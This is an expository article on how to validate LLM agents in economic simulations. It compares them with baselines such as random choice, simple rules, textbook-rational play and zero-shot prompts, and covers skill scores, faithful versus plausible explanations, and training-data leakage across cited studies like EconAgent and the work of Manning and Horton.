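# Comparing LLM agents with zero-shot baselines in economic simulation: how to tell realistic reasoning from plausible text

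## LLM agents in economic simulation and three claims about their reasoning

An economic simulation is a computer program in which artificial households, firms or traders make decisions round after round, and those decisions determine prices, wages and employment. Economists use such programs to study questions they cannot test on a real economy, such as what would happen if a central bank doubled its interest rate. For decades programmers either wrote the decision rules or trained small neural networks to maximise a reward. Since about 2023 researchers have also used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the decisions. An LLM returns a decision and, on request, a fluent paragraph of reasons for it. Researchers disagree about how much evidence that paragraph provides of realistic reasoning.

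A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it first on a huge body of writing and then on instructions with good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the part of it that describes whom the model should answer as is the persona ("You are a 40-year-old nurse with a mortgage"). An LLM agent is a language model with a persona, some information about its situation and often a memory or tools. Researchers ask it for decisions repeatedly. The agents in a simulation are often a single model given a different prompt for each agent.

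Each round begins with a signal, meaning the economic information that an agent receives before deciding: a price, a wage offer, an interest rate. The model may then write out some stated reasoning. It returns a decision in a form the program can read, usually a number. The program adds up all the decisions, works out new prices and wages, and sends these out as the next round's signals. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, write an agent as a function

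f(m, s) = a

which turns an incoming message m and the current state s of the environment into an action a. The formula has no symbol for reasons. Only the actions move the economy. Reasons that the model writes before its decision can still influence that decision, because it predicts each new piece of text from the text so far. Reasons that it writes afterwards come too late to affect that round.

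### EconAgent

*EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of a whole economy built on this pattern. It simulated 100 households over 240 months using GPT-3.5-turbo-0613, which newer OpenAI models have long since replaced. One run cost about $30 and took two hours.

Every household has a name, an age and a job. Ages and wages follow American data for 2018. The sample prompt describes Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York. He can expect to earn $84,144.58 this month, less than last month because of "the deflation of the labor market". Essential goods cost $135.82, and his savings of $12,456.42 earn 3% interest. Li and colleagues then ask for two numbers between 0 and 1: his willingness to work, and the share of his savings and income to spend on essential goods.

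The rest is arithmetic. A household with a work value of 0.8 works that month with probability 0.8, and if it works it adds 168 hours of production to the stock of goods. The spending shares determine total demand D, which the program compares with the stock G:

imbalance = (D − G) / max(D, G)

If households want 125 units and the shops hold 100, the imbalance is 25/125, or 0.2. The price then rises by a random amount of at most a tenth of that (2%), and each wage by at most a twentieth (1%). The government taxes incomes on the 2018 federal schedule and shares the revenue out equally. Once a year the bank resets its interest rate r by a Taylor rule, a standard formula that ties the rate to inflation π and unemployment u:

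r = 1% + 2% + 0.5 × (π − 2%) + 0.5 × (4% − u), and never below zero

With inflation at 2% and unemployment at 4%, the rate is 3%. The next month's prompts include the new figures and a record of the previous month. At the end of each quarter, the model also writes a "reflection" on the state of the markets, meant to inform later decisions.

Li and colleagues offered mostly aggregate statistics as evidence of realism. In the economy with LLM agents, inflation stayed between −5% and 5% after the third year, while in the rule-based and trained economies it varied far more, at times exceeding 20%. Unemployment generally ran between 2% and 12%, compared with around 46% among agents trained by reinforcement learning. The LLM economy also reproduced two textbook regularities: wages rose more slowly in years of high unemployment (the Phillips curve, with a correlation of −0.619), and output grew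 more slowly when unemployment was rising (Okun's law, −0.918). The rule-based agents produced the reverse of the Phillips curve. When Li and colleagues removed the LLM agents' quarterly reflection, inflation came close to 15% in the early years.

Li and colleagues also ran a regression for each household to see which signals affected its decisions. Savings had a statistically significant effect on spending in all 100 households, while the interest rate did in only 49. They found the overall pattern consistent with economic common sense, but they counted significant effects without giving their direction, so a household that spent more when its savings shrank would also have been counted.

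None of this evidence consists of explanations, since the agents answer the decision prompt with only two numbers. Li and colleagues use the agents' own words as illustrations. One of their behavioural findings was that households spent a significantly smaller share of their wealth in the year of highest unemployment than in the year of lowest. To explain it, they picked one household at random, gave the model its conversations from the high-unemployment year, and asked for a rationale. The reply cited "continued deflation in the labor market" and a need for caution, and Li and colleagues took it to demonstrate that agents perceive macroeconomic trends.

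The rationale demonstrates rather little, because the model wrote it with a record of the finished decisions. Even the odd phrase about deflation in the labour market echoes the wording of the prompts, and anyone with the same record could have written the same paragraph. Li and colleagues also quote a reflection from a run in which they had added the COVID-19 emergency to the prompts, as "demonstrating its human-like decisions", although a reflection is text, not a decision. The run without reflections comes closest to testing the agents' words, and it suggests that having reflections in memory changes the economy's path. It cannot show that any given reflection reports why a household spent what it did.

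### Three claims about one household

Someone who calls an LLM agent in an economic simulation realistic may mean that its decisions are human-like, that its explanations are human-like, or that its explanations are faithful. Decisions and explanations are human-like if they resemble what people do or say in the same situation, as measured against human data. An explanation is faithful if it describes what determined the model's decision. Both are stronger claims than plausibility, which requires only that a reader find the explanation convincing. Realistic reasoning, in any useful sense, is both human-like and faithful.

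Dana is a hypothetical nurse who takes home $4,000 a month and has a variable-rate mortgage. When the central bank raises its rate from 3% to 5%, her monthly payment goes up by $200. Suppose most real households in her position cut their other spending by about 5% and mention the mortgage when an interviewer asks why.

One model, playing a nurse named Dana, makes a human-like decision to cut spending by 5%, but writes that she is equating the marginal utility of consumption across periods, which is not how a nurse would talk. The explanation also doesn't describe how the model reached its decision. When the researcher varies the prompt, the model returns a 5% cut whenever the word "raised" appears, even if the rate has only gone from 3% to 3.1%.

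Another model, playing a woman whose mortgage payments are rising, writes that she will have to skip her holiday and watch her grocery spending, but then increases her spending by 30%. That figure depends only on the age in the persona. The explanation is much like those the real households gave, but neither the spending increase nor the way the model arrived at it is human-like.

The model might instead halve Dana's spending and write, "The rate is above 4%, so I halve my spending." The researcher tries twenty different rates and finds that the cut appears exactly when the rate passes 4%. The explanation is therefore faithful, but both the explanation and the spending cut are strange.

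The difficult case is a model that cuts Dana's spending by 5% and gives her mortgage as the reason. Both the decision and the explanation match the survey, and nothing in the transcript looks wrong. But when the researcher changes the persona so that Dana rents and owes nothing, the model still cuts her spending by 5%, so the mortgage did not cause the original cut. Rereading the transcript would not have revealed this. A more humanlike explanation would not have helped either, because people's own explanations can also be justifications of a choice that something else had already settled.

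### Whether a wrong reason matters if the prediction is right

An economist might not care why Dana spends as she does, as long as the simulation gets her spending right. Milton Friedman made the classic case for this view in 1953, arguing that a theory should be judged by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. In his example, a theory that assumes an expert billiard player solves the equations of motion predicts the player's shots well, even though he does no such thing. Friedman also distrusted stated reasons. He compared testing a theory of business by asking businessmen why they set their prices to testing a theory of longevity by asking octogenarians how they lived so long. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) cites Friedman's argument as one possible defence of LLM agents.

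On the "as if" view, the evidence for EconAgent is the Phillips curve it produces, not its quoted rationale. But the view also requires a theory to predict facts that were not used to build it, as Friedman argued, and EconAgent doesn't clearly do this. The Phillips curve and Okun's law are standard in macroeconomics textbooks, and GPT-3.5 very probably learned from text that describes both. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results only replicate known patterns.

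The standard reply to the "as if" argument in policy work is Robert Lucas's. His *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. The equations in a forecasting model summarise how people decide under the policy in force at the time. If the policy changes, people who notice will decide differently, so the equations will change too.

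His simplest example is a consumer who spends a fraction k of permanent income, roughly the steady income that she can expect from now on. She estimates it from what she has earned so far, and an observer who watches her for years will find that this rule fits well:

spending = k(1 − β)y₀ + kβ(1 − λ)(y₀ + λy₁ + λ²y₂ + …)

Here y₀ is this year's income, y₁ last year's and so on; β is her discount factor, and λ sets how slowly old incomes lose their weight. Suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. With k at 0.9, she immediately spends $900 more, because she knows the money will keep coming. The fitted rule treats the supplement as one more fluctuation. With β at 0.95 and λ at 0.7 (invented values), it predicts an increase of 900 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about $300, in the first year. In this case the gap between the prediction and her actual spending closes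 over time. Lucas showed that it may never close if the supplement grows from year to year. In another example, he estimated that an investment tax credit that firms know is temporary could have about 4.5 times the effect predicted by a standard calculation, which treats the credit as permanent.

The model that cuts Dana's spending with or without a mortgage has the same limitation as the fitted rule. It predicts well as long as every household has a mortgage and rates rise in the usual way. If the government caps mortgage payments, the simulated households will keep cutting their spending after real households like Dana's have stopped. Lucas's argument is about having the right mechanism, which a researcher could test by changing the inputs, without reading the agent's explanations. Those explanations matter when someone presents them as an account of the mechanism, because they then have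 to be faithful to it.

Horton and colleagues argue that LLM agents are less exposed to Lucas's criticism than older simulations, because they can reason about a changed environment, whereas older agents follow hard-coded rules. They may be right, but their argument assumes that an agent's decision follows from its reasoning and that its reasoning adapts as a person's would. Both are open empirical questions. Aggregate results cannot settle them because, as Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, very different individual rules can produce the same aggregate pattern. Older simulations have this problem too. Even "zero-intelligence" traders, which bid at random within a budget, can bring a market close to its equilibrium price. But critics could at least read the rules in those simulations, while an LLM agent's rules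 are somewhere in the model's weights.

### Hypotheses and transcripts

The best case for LLM agents rests on a much weaker claim about them. Horton and colleagues call the simulated subject *Homo silicus*, by analogy with *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. A researcher gives it resources, information and preferences, and watches what it does. They regard this as closer to theorising than to collecting data. For them, it is a cheap way to find out which ideas are worth testing in experiments on people, and the ideas must still be judged by the results of those experiments.

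In one example, Horton and colleagues start from a 1986 survey in which 82% of respondents found it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. They used 2,400 model calls to put the question to GPT-4 under personas ranging from socialist to libertarian, with new prices from $16 to $100. Left-leaning personas objected more, and larger increases drew more objections. The original survey reported little about its respondents, so the link with politics is a new hypothesis about people.

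An explanation need not be faithful to suggest a useful hypothesis. Horton and colleagues imagine a simulated job seeker who takes a lower starting wage at a large firm and mentions the risk of layoffs at small ones. If that remark leads an economist to measure layoff risk, it has been useful, whatever produced the choice. They go further, though, when they list among the advantages of LLM agents that researchers can often read the responses to "study the reasoning behind their choices". That requires the explanations to be faithful, and a good record of suggesting hypotheses doesn't show that they are.

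Critics in 2025 and 2026 objected mainly to this slide from one use to the other. Wang and colleagues dispute even the human-likeness of the decisions. In their review of the literature, LLM agents showed weaker aversion to losses than people and a stronger preference for money now over money later, which would matter a good deal for a household facing a rate rise. Taillandier and colleagues turn to the people who judge the simulations. They define the "fluency fallacy" as the evaluators' systematic failure to tell valid decisions from invalid ones when a fluent justification comes with both, and they propose a measure:

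FF = 1 − AUC

Evaluators score each decision for plausibility, and an independent check, such as whether a budget balances, establishes whether the decision was valid. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision has a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen invalid one. Perfect judges have an FF of 0, and judges who guess at random have an FF of 0.5. An FF above 0.5 means that the prose is misleading the judges. This is so far only a proposal, so how badly economists in particular do is still a guess.

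Taillandier and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, hiding the prose and judging agents only on their recorded transactions. This would keep the prose from swaying judgments of the decisions, but it leaves the explanations unexamined. They also suggest changing one input at a time to see whether the decision moves in the direction that theory predicts. This is more useful here because it is how the researcher caught the model's faulty explanation about Dana's mortgage.

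In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) criticize much of the literature for relying on "demonstration-style validation", in which a few hand-picked transcripts serve as evidence of realism, with little information about how results vary between runs and little comparison with explicit baselines. Many different decision rules can produce equally convincing text, and fine-tuning a model on stories about people may improve how it describes motives without making it act on them when incentives change.

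This criticism applies to EconAgent's quoted rationale, which is one reply from one household, but not to its aggregate results, because Li and colleagues repeated their simulation five times and compared it with four other kinds of agent. Those four were all rule-based or trained by reinforcement learning. None was GPT-3.5 asked directly for the same two numbers, without a life story or a memory.

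## Choosing the baseline an agent has to beat

The households' personas and memories might contribute a lot to EconAgent's results, or nothing. A researcher can test this by running the same model without the part being tested and comparing both sets of decisions with human data. If nothing else has changed, that part's contribution is the difference in how closely the two sets match the human data.

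That condition is hard to meet. An LLM agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning differ in dozens of ways, so if the LLM agent wins, we know that something about it helps but not what. The most informative baseline is usually the one most like the agent. The table below lists baselines from least to most similar, using the example of Dana, the nurse with the variable-rate mortgage, cutting her spending after a rate rise.

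| Baseline | What it predicts for Dana | What beating it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any cut from 0% to 100%, all equally likely | The rules of the simulation produce the result whatever the agents do |
| Simple rule | No change, or the average cut after the last rate rise | The result is ordinary inertia |
| Textbook-rational play | The cut that maximises her lifetime utility | The agent is only solving the textbook problem |
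| Zero-shot model | The model's answer to a bare question about a rate rise | The model's general knowledge is enough |
| Model with a persona | Its answer when the prompt also describes Dana | The description is enough |
| Model with all the agent's information in one prompt | Its answer when the prompt adds her history and every signal the agent received | The information is enough, without memory modules, reflection or repeated interaction |
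| Model asked for the final outcome | Its direct guess at the fall in total spending | The model could have stated the result without a simulation |

A baseline further down can be easier to beat than one above it. In one of the experiments below, a zero-shot model predicts people's behavior worse than random choice does.

### Measuring the gain

A skill score expresses the size of a win:

skill = 1 − D(agent, human) / D(baseline, human)

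D is a distance between two distributions of decisions. One common choice, the Wasserstein distance, is the average amount by which simulated choices would have to move to match the human ones. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means the agent is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it is worse.

Suppose that a zero-shot model is 0.40 away from the human data, a single prompt with all the agent's information is 0.22 away, and the full agent is 0.20 away. The agent's skill is 1 − 0.20/0.40, or 50%, against the zero-shot model, but only 1 − 0.20/0.22, or 9%, against the information-matched prompt. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the first would credit the agent's design with an improvement that came almost entirely from the information in its prompt.

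Even a perfect simulation would not reach a distance of zero, because a human sample is noisy. A researcher can estimate the noise by randomly splitting the human sample in half many times and averaging the distance between the halves. This slightly overstates the noise, since each half is smaller than the full sample. If the average is about 0.19, the agent and the single prompt are both about as close to the human sample as its halves are to each other, so the 9% difference is not evidence that the agent is better.

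If the halves are only 0.05 apart, there is still room to improve, and the score can take account of it. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − best achievable error)

With 0.05 as the best achievable error, the agent's completeness against the single prompt is 0.02/0.17, or 12%.

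Real skill scores vary a good deal with the decision. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, simulated the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers part of 100 coins and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. They gave 1,000 agents the measured traits of 1,000 real Americans, such as altruism and risk aversion, using either all 21 traits or a selection of six. Their distances to human data give these skill scores against the same model without a persona:

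| Model | Offers, 6 traits | Offers, 21 traits | Responses, 6 traits | Responses, 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 18% | 53% | 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14% | 13% | 36% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 23% | 64% | 24% |

The personas helped much more with responses than with offers, except for Gemini with 21 traits. Some of the gain on offers may be an artefact, because Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. At that setting, a thousand identical prompts return nearly identical offers, so a thousand different personas would add some spread even if the traits were nonsense. Shuffling the trait values among the personas would make a fairer baseline, because it keeps the variety and removes the information about real people.

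### Zero-intelligence traders

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), by Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, is the classic evidence that random choice is worth testing as a baseline, even though it sounds too weak. Gode and Sunder ran a double auction, a market in which buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices until a pair agrees. Each buyer had a value for the good and each seller had a cost. They measured efficiency as the traders' total profit divided by the largest total possible, expressed as a percentage.

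Gode and Sunder ran five such markets with graduate business students as the traders, then again with computer traders that picked prices at random. The students averaged 97.6% efficiency. Random traders that could trade at a loss averaged 78.3%. When Gode and Sunder barred buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking below their cost, random traders averaged 98.7%, slightly more than the students.

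The constrained traders had no memory, no strategy and no wish for profit. The auction's rules and the ban on losses were enough to produce an efficient market, so efficiency in such a market is not evidence that the traders are intelligent. The result has limits, since Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the same random traders miss the equilibrium price when supply and demand are lopsided. Still, anyone who validates a simulation by an aggregate pattern has to check whether random agents would also produce it.

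The program's price and wage rules could produce EconAgent's Phillips curve by linking wages to employment, whoever makes the decisions. The rule-based agents produced the reverse relationship, so the price and wage rules don't force a Phillips curve on every kind of agent, but that doesn't show that agents have to respond sensibly to signals to produce one. A sharper test would be to shuffle the numbers the LLM households returned across households and months, then run the economy on the shuffled numbers. This would keep the same mix of cautious and generous spending but remove the connection between a household's situation and its decision. If the Phillips curve still appeared, the households' reasoning could not be responsible for it.

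### Simple rules and rational play

Economic variables often stay unchanged from one period to the next, so "no change" is a strong forecast. Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair's *FOMC in Silico* (on the programme for the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models in Macroeconomics* session in January 2027) simulates the committee that sets American interest rates. Over 215 meetings from 2000 to 2026, the simulation predicted the rate to within a quarter of a percentage point 93% of the time, with an average error of 0.091 points. Over longer horizons, it tracked the actual rate better than the Taylor rule.

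The 93% is less impressive than it looks because the committee rarely moves by more than a quarter point. By a rough count, it did so at about one meeting in eight over this period, so a constant forecast of "no change" would have been within a quarter point at nearly nine meetings in ten, with an average error of about 0.13 points. On these figures, the simulation's skill against "no change" is around 30%, a real but modest gain for a system that models each member's views.

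Rational play is a baseline of a different kind, because an agent can match it and still be unlike people. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes that this is what language models generally do in well-known games. Teo writes human decisions as the textbook answer plus a correction, and model decisions as the textbook answer alone:

y_human = y_strategic + δ

y_LLM = y_strategic

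People have limited memory and attention, and the correction δ is the effect of those limits on their choices. Teo argues that a model has read the solutions to the standard games and can retrieve them without working under these limits. It should show its own correction only in unfamiliar games, and that correction should differ in structure from the human one. If Teo is right, better prompting will not make an LLM agent human-like, and LLM agents can replace people only where δ is small.

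Some of the comparisons Teo collects fit this account. In beauty contests, where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, models' guesses are closer to the theoretical solution than people's. Other comparisons fit badly. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the most famous game in game theory, the textbook answer is never to cooperate, but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Models also tend to make fairer offers than people in games where the theoretical solution is to keep nearly everything. Training that rewards helpfulness is a more likely explanation for this than retrieval of the textbook solution.

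The account is still a useful reminder to compare the agent's behaviour with both people's behaviour and the predictions of textbook theory. A close match to both shows little, since people happen to behave as theory predicts in that setting. A better theory can also serve as the baseline. Liang reports that behavioural models with only a few parameters predict people's valuations of simple lotteries almost as well as flexible machine learning does. In such settings, an LLM agent has to beat a theory that already includes human biases.

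### The unmodified model in new games

Standard games also appear in training data, which makes it hard to tell prediction from recall. To address this, Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, invented new games. They started from a known game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they asked for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the opponent asks for 20. Someone who expects that asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Economists call these levels of reasoning, with asking for 20 as level 0.

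In the original experiment, with 108 students, 30% asked for 18 and 32% for 17. Zero-shot GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs. Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts, most of them describing a player who thinks a certain number of steps ahead, and found the mixture that best matched the students. They measured the fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the share of people who make a choice and q the share of agents who do. It grows quickly when people often do something that the agents almost never do. The mixture cut it from 2.7 to 0.3, a skill score of 89%.

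A player who picked all ten numbers equally often would have a divergence of about 0.54 from the students' published choices, or 0.77 if the logarithm is in base 2. Random play was therefore much closer to the students than zero-shot GPT-4o was, and the mixture's skill against random play is only about 45% to 60%.

A good fit to one experiment is also easy to achieve. Manning and Horton built another mixture out of agents with instructions such as "You always pick 17", and its divergence from the students was exactly zero. In two variants of the game with different payoffs, where people shifted towards higher numbers, these agents kept picking the same numbers and did worse than the unmodified model. The agents that reasoned in levels adapted, with skill scores of 84% and 71% against zero-shot GPT-4o. In four newly written games, with 955 online participants, they reduced the divergence by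 at least 53%. In two of these games, they also predicted the participants' choices better than the original students' choices did. Few studies compare their simulations with the nearest existing human data in this way.

For the largest test, Manning and Horton randomly selected 1,500 games from 883,320 possible ones, which differed in the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it. They fixed their agents and most of the analysis in advance. After exclusions, 4,249 people played 1,490 of the games. For each game, Manning and Horton compared the probabilities that the agents and each baseline had assigned to the choices people made. To avoid probabilities of zero, they mixed 20% random play into every prediction that didn't already include some.

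| Baseline | How many times more probability the level-based agents gave to people's choices |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-4o | 1.54 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, a behavioural theory of levels of reasoning | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium, the rational solution | 1.38 |
| All numbers equally likely | 1.22 |

The agents beat every baseline, and because the games were randomly sampled, the result holds for the whole family of games and not only for the ones Manning and Horton tested. But the agents' smallest margin was over random choice. They gave people's actual decisions 1.22 times as much probability as random choice did, and 1.54 times as much as zero-shot GPT-4o did, so random choice gave those decisions about 1.26 times as much probability as zero-shot GPT-4o. The headline comparison in the paper's abstract is with baselines that all predicted people's decisions less well than random choice.

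The level-based agents were given a theory and also wrote out their thoughts before choosing, while the zero-shot model apparently got only the rules of the game. The written reasoning alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because agents with the personas of historical figures barely improved on the zero-shot model even in the original game. Testing a zero-shot model with the same thinking step and no theory would settle whether it does.

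### Personas, memory and information

Personas based on real study participants ought to help more than a persona of Julius Caesar. *Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 522 Koreans in their thirties who had answered 65 questions about their background, tastes and family. The participants said whether they would attend a concert and an art exhibition at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could choose the price, and how much they would pay. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 then tried to predict each person's answers.

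Choi and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether elaborate prompts beat a plain one, and they did not. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o got every answer right for 4.02% of people. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 2.49%, retrieving relevant parts of the persona gave 3.07%, and adding examples from three similar people gave 1.72%. Rewriting the questionnaire as a life story brought the plain prompt down to 0.19%. Qwen with a plain prompt did best, at 4.41%.

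All of these prompts contained the persona, so the experiment can't show what the persona itself adds, but comparing the models with a simple rule gives some idea. The published accuracy figures imply that 409 of the 522 people were willing to attend the concert at a price of their choosing, so answering "yes" for everybody would have been right 78.4% of the time. GPT-4o was right 70.5% of the time and Qwen 76.8%, even though both had the 65 answers and the person's real reply to the previous question. Only Llama beat the rule, at 80.8%. For the exhibition, the same rule would have scored 62.6%, and all three models beat it, with GPT-4o reaching 76.4%. The persona and earlier replies evidently carry some usable information, but on the concert question GPT-4o did worse than a rule that ignores them.

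The models looked more human-like at the group level. With the plain prompt, 72% of the factors Choi and colleagues examined moved GPT-4o's answers in the same direction as people's, and 86% did so for Llama. A simulation of total ticket sales might therefore be useful even if it gets most individual buyers wrong.

In *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware LLM-Driven Generative System*, Chen and Chen (2026) built SAMAS, a simulated economy of 100 agents. In addition to a persona, they gave each agent a memory summarizing its own recent experience, which fades over time, and information about what similar people had been doing. They used GPT-3.5 for the main comparison and scored the economy on how closely its fluctuations resembled real ones and how often its booms and recessions came at the right time.

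| Agents | Realism of fluctuations | Turning points, yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Simple rules | 51.8% | 46.0% |
| Complex rules | 60.5% | 49.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 55.4% |
| Simple LLM agents | 75.8% | 60.1% |
| SAMAS | 81.5% | 70.9% |

These baselines are better than EconAgent's because they include a simpler LLM agent. If a realism score of 100% is perfect, SAMAS closes 81% of the gap between the random agents and a perfect score, but only 24% of the gap for the simple LLM agents. The second figure is the relevant one for a claim about memory, but it combines the effect of how SAMAS organises its memory with the effect of the information in it. The simple agents followed written instructions and didn't receive the same summaries, and SAMAS used 19% more text in the daily simulation and 40% more in the yearly one. A baseline that gave an LLM the same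 history in a single prompt would separate the two effects. Chen and Chen also don't define either score with a formula or report how much the results vary between runs, so it is hard to judge whether a gap of 5.7 points is large.

Newer models changed SAMAS's realism score little: it was 82.3% with DeepSeek-V3 and 82.5% with Grok-3. Running 1,000 agents instead of 100 also gave 82.5%. Chen and Chen didn't rerun the simple agents with the newer models, so those agents might now score as well as SAMAS.

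### Asking for the outcome directly

A simulation with thousands of model calls is a waste of money if one call gives the same answer. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) tested whether one call is enough. Their system used GPT-4 to propose hypotheses about a social situation, create agents, run the experiment and analyse the results. They ran it on bargaining over a mug, a bail hearing, a job interview and an art auction, which took about five hours and cost over $1,000 in total. They then described the experiments to GPT-4 and asked it to predict the results.

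GPT-4 predicted the correct sign for 10 of the 12 effects, and it correctly predicted whether the effect would be statistically significant for 10 of the 12. But its predicted effects were on average 13.2 times too large, or 5.3 times excluding the worst prediction.

The auction allowed a closer comparison. Three bidders had private budgets between $50 and $350, in every combination, and GPT-4 predicted the final price of each auction. Theory predicts a price close to the second-highest budget, since bidding stops when only one bidder is left. The table gives the mean squared error of each prediction against the simulated prices, excluding auctions that hit the conversation length limit.

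| Prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked directly | 8,628 |
| GPT-4, given a regression fitted to the other auctions | 1,505 |
| The regression alone | 725 |
| Auction theory | 128 |

An error of 8,628 corresponds to missing the price by about $93. Manning and colleagues conclude that the model "knows more than it can (immediately) tell" and that the simulation elicits this knowledge. The comparison supports part of their conclusion, since the simulated bidders produced something that GPT-4 did not state when asked.

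GPT-4's direct predictions were an easy baseline to beat, though. Their mean squared error was more than twice what a forecaster would get by always guessing the average price, which is roughly the variance of the simulated prices (3,879). The textbook rule, which takes one line and no model calls, reproduced the simulation almost perfectly. The predictions were also scored against the simulation rather than human bidders, so the experiment shows only that simulating the auction and asking the model for the price give different answers. Theory and earlier evidence from real auctions suggest that the simulated answer was better in this case. A newer model might name the second-highest budget when asked, and then the auction would no longer show an advantage for simulation.

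### Recall that passes for simulation

Sometimes a model can state the outcome because it was in the training data. This data leakage is an alternative explanation for nearly every success against a historical record. SAMAS is especially vulnerable to it because Chen and Chen want their agents to draw on what the model has learned about the Great Depression, the oil crises of the 1970s and the crash of 2008, and they score the simulation on the timing of real booms and recessions. A model that has learned the dates of those recessions could reproduce their timing even if its simulated households behaved unrealistically. Chen and Chen report no test for this.

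In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested GPT-4o's recall of past economic indicators, stock indices and share prices. For dates before its training data ended in October 2023, the model often gave exact values. Telling it to use only information available at the time did not prevent this. Masking names and dates in the text did not prevent it either, because the model could infer them from the remaining clues.

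Lopez-Lira and colleagues' main argument rests more on logic than on how GPT-4o behaves. If a model has seen the true values for a period, either skill or memory would produce correct forecasts, so no number of correct forecasts for that period can distinguish the two. They add that any memorisation a researcher finds is only a lower bound, because a model that fails to recite a figure on request may still remember enough to bias its forecast towards it.

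The obvious remedy is to test the model on events after its training data ends. *ChatMacro* (2026), by Alam, Boyle and colleagues, found that ChatGPT's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as those from standard methods when it was told to imagine an earlier date, but largely inaccurate and out of date when collected in real time, before the outcome was known. In another paper from the same Economic Association session, Wendy Dunn and colleagues found a similar drop in a task that involved no forecasting. Models sorting passages from the minutes of Federal Reserve meetings by topic did extremely well on text from before 2025 and substantially worse on new text.

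An agent's accuracy can drop after the cutoff even if there was no leakage, because some periods are harder to predict than others. The skill score helps distinguish the two causes. If the agent's error and the error of a "no change" forecast both double after the cutoff, the skill stays the same and the period was probably just harder. Leakage is the likelier explanation if the agent's skill falls from 60% to 5%.

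Testing after the cutoff also leaves little data. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), which tested GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 almost entirely on dates after late 2023, acknowledges that this reduces statistical power. Every new model also has a later cutoff, so its training data may include the old test questions. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids this by scoring models on estimates of official indicators made before the figures are published. Economists at the Bank of England instead used an old model, GPT-3.5, because its training data ended before the British inflation surge.

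Leakage is harder to detect when the model's training data describes a kind of behaviour rather than a particular number. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported that populations of LLM agents develop shared conventions without central direction. Randomly paired agents each picked a word, earning points if the words matched and losing points if they didn't. After enough rounds the whole population used the same word.

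Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the agents might already know how such games go. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful word. Fewer, but still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The record of play would look the same whether the agents had discovered a convention or were following what they had learned about such games in training.

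In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli pointed out that every model they queried described the game as having one opponent. If agents had followed the advice to stick with the first word that worked, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would have stayed divided. They also cited results that a memorised outcome doesn't easily explain. Small committed minorities overturned established conventions, and some populations of Llama 3.1 agents switched conventions without any such minority.

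The reply is more convincing about this experiment. A model that recognises a game could be reciting, but recognition alone doesn't show that it is, and the Llama populations did not behave as a "converge and stay there" script would predict. But Barrie and Törnberg's general point still holds, as Flint Ashery and colleagues partly concede. They mention that in informal tests of the ultimatum game in early 2024, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature. This suggests that leakage could spoil such experiments, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model's statement that it relied on the literature is itself stated reasoning and may be no more faithful than Dana's remark about her mortgage.

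For a simulation of a published experiment, the easiest precaution is to ask the model for the result. If it answers correctly, reproducing the result is no longer evidence that the agents behave like people. A wrong answer makes leakage less likely but doesn't rule it out, for the reason Lopez-Lira and colleagues give. New games like Manning and Horton's offer stronger protection because no one had played them, so there were no results to memorize.

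### Better predictions and faithful reasons

If an agent beats random choice, the textbook prediction and the information-matched prompt, either in new games or on data from after the training cutoff, then its decisions are human-like, and its design is partly responsible.

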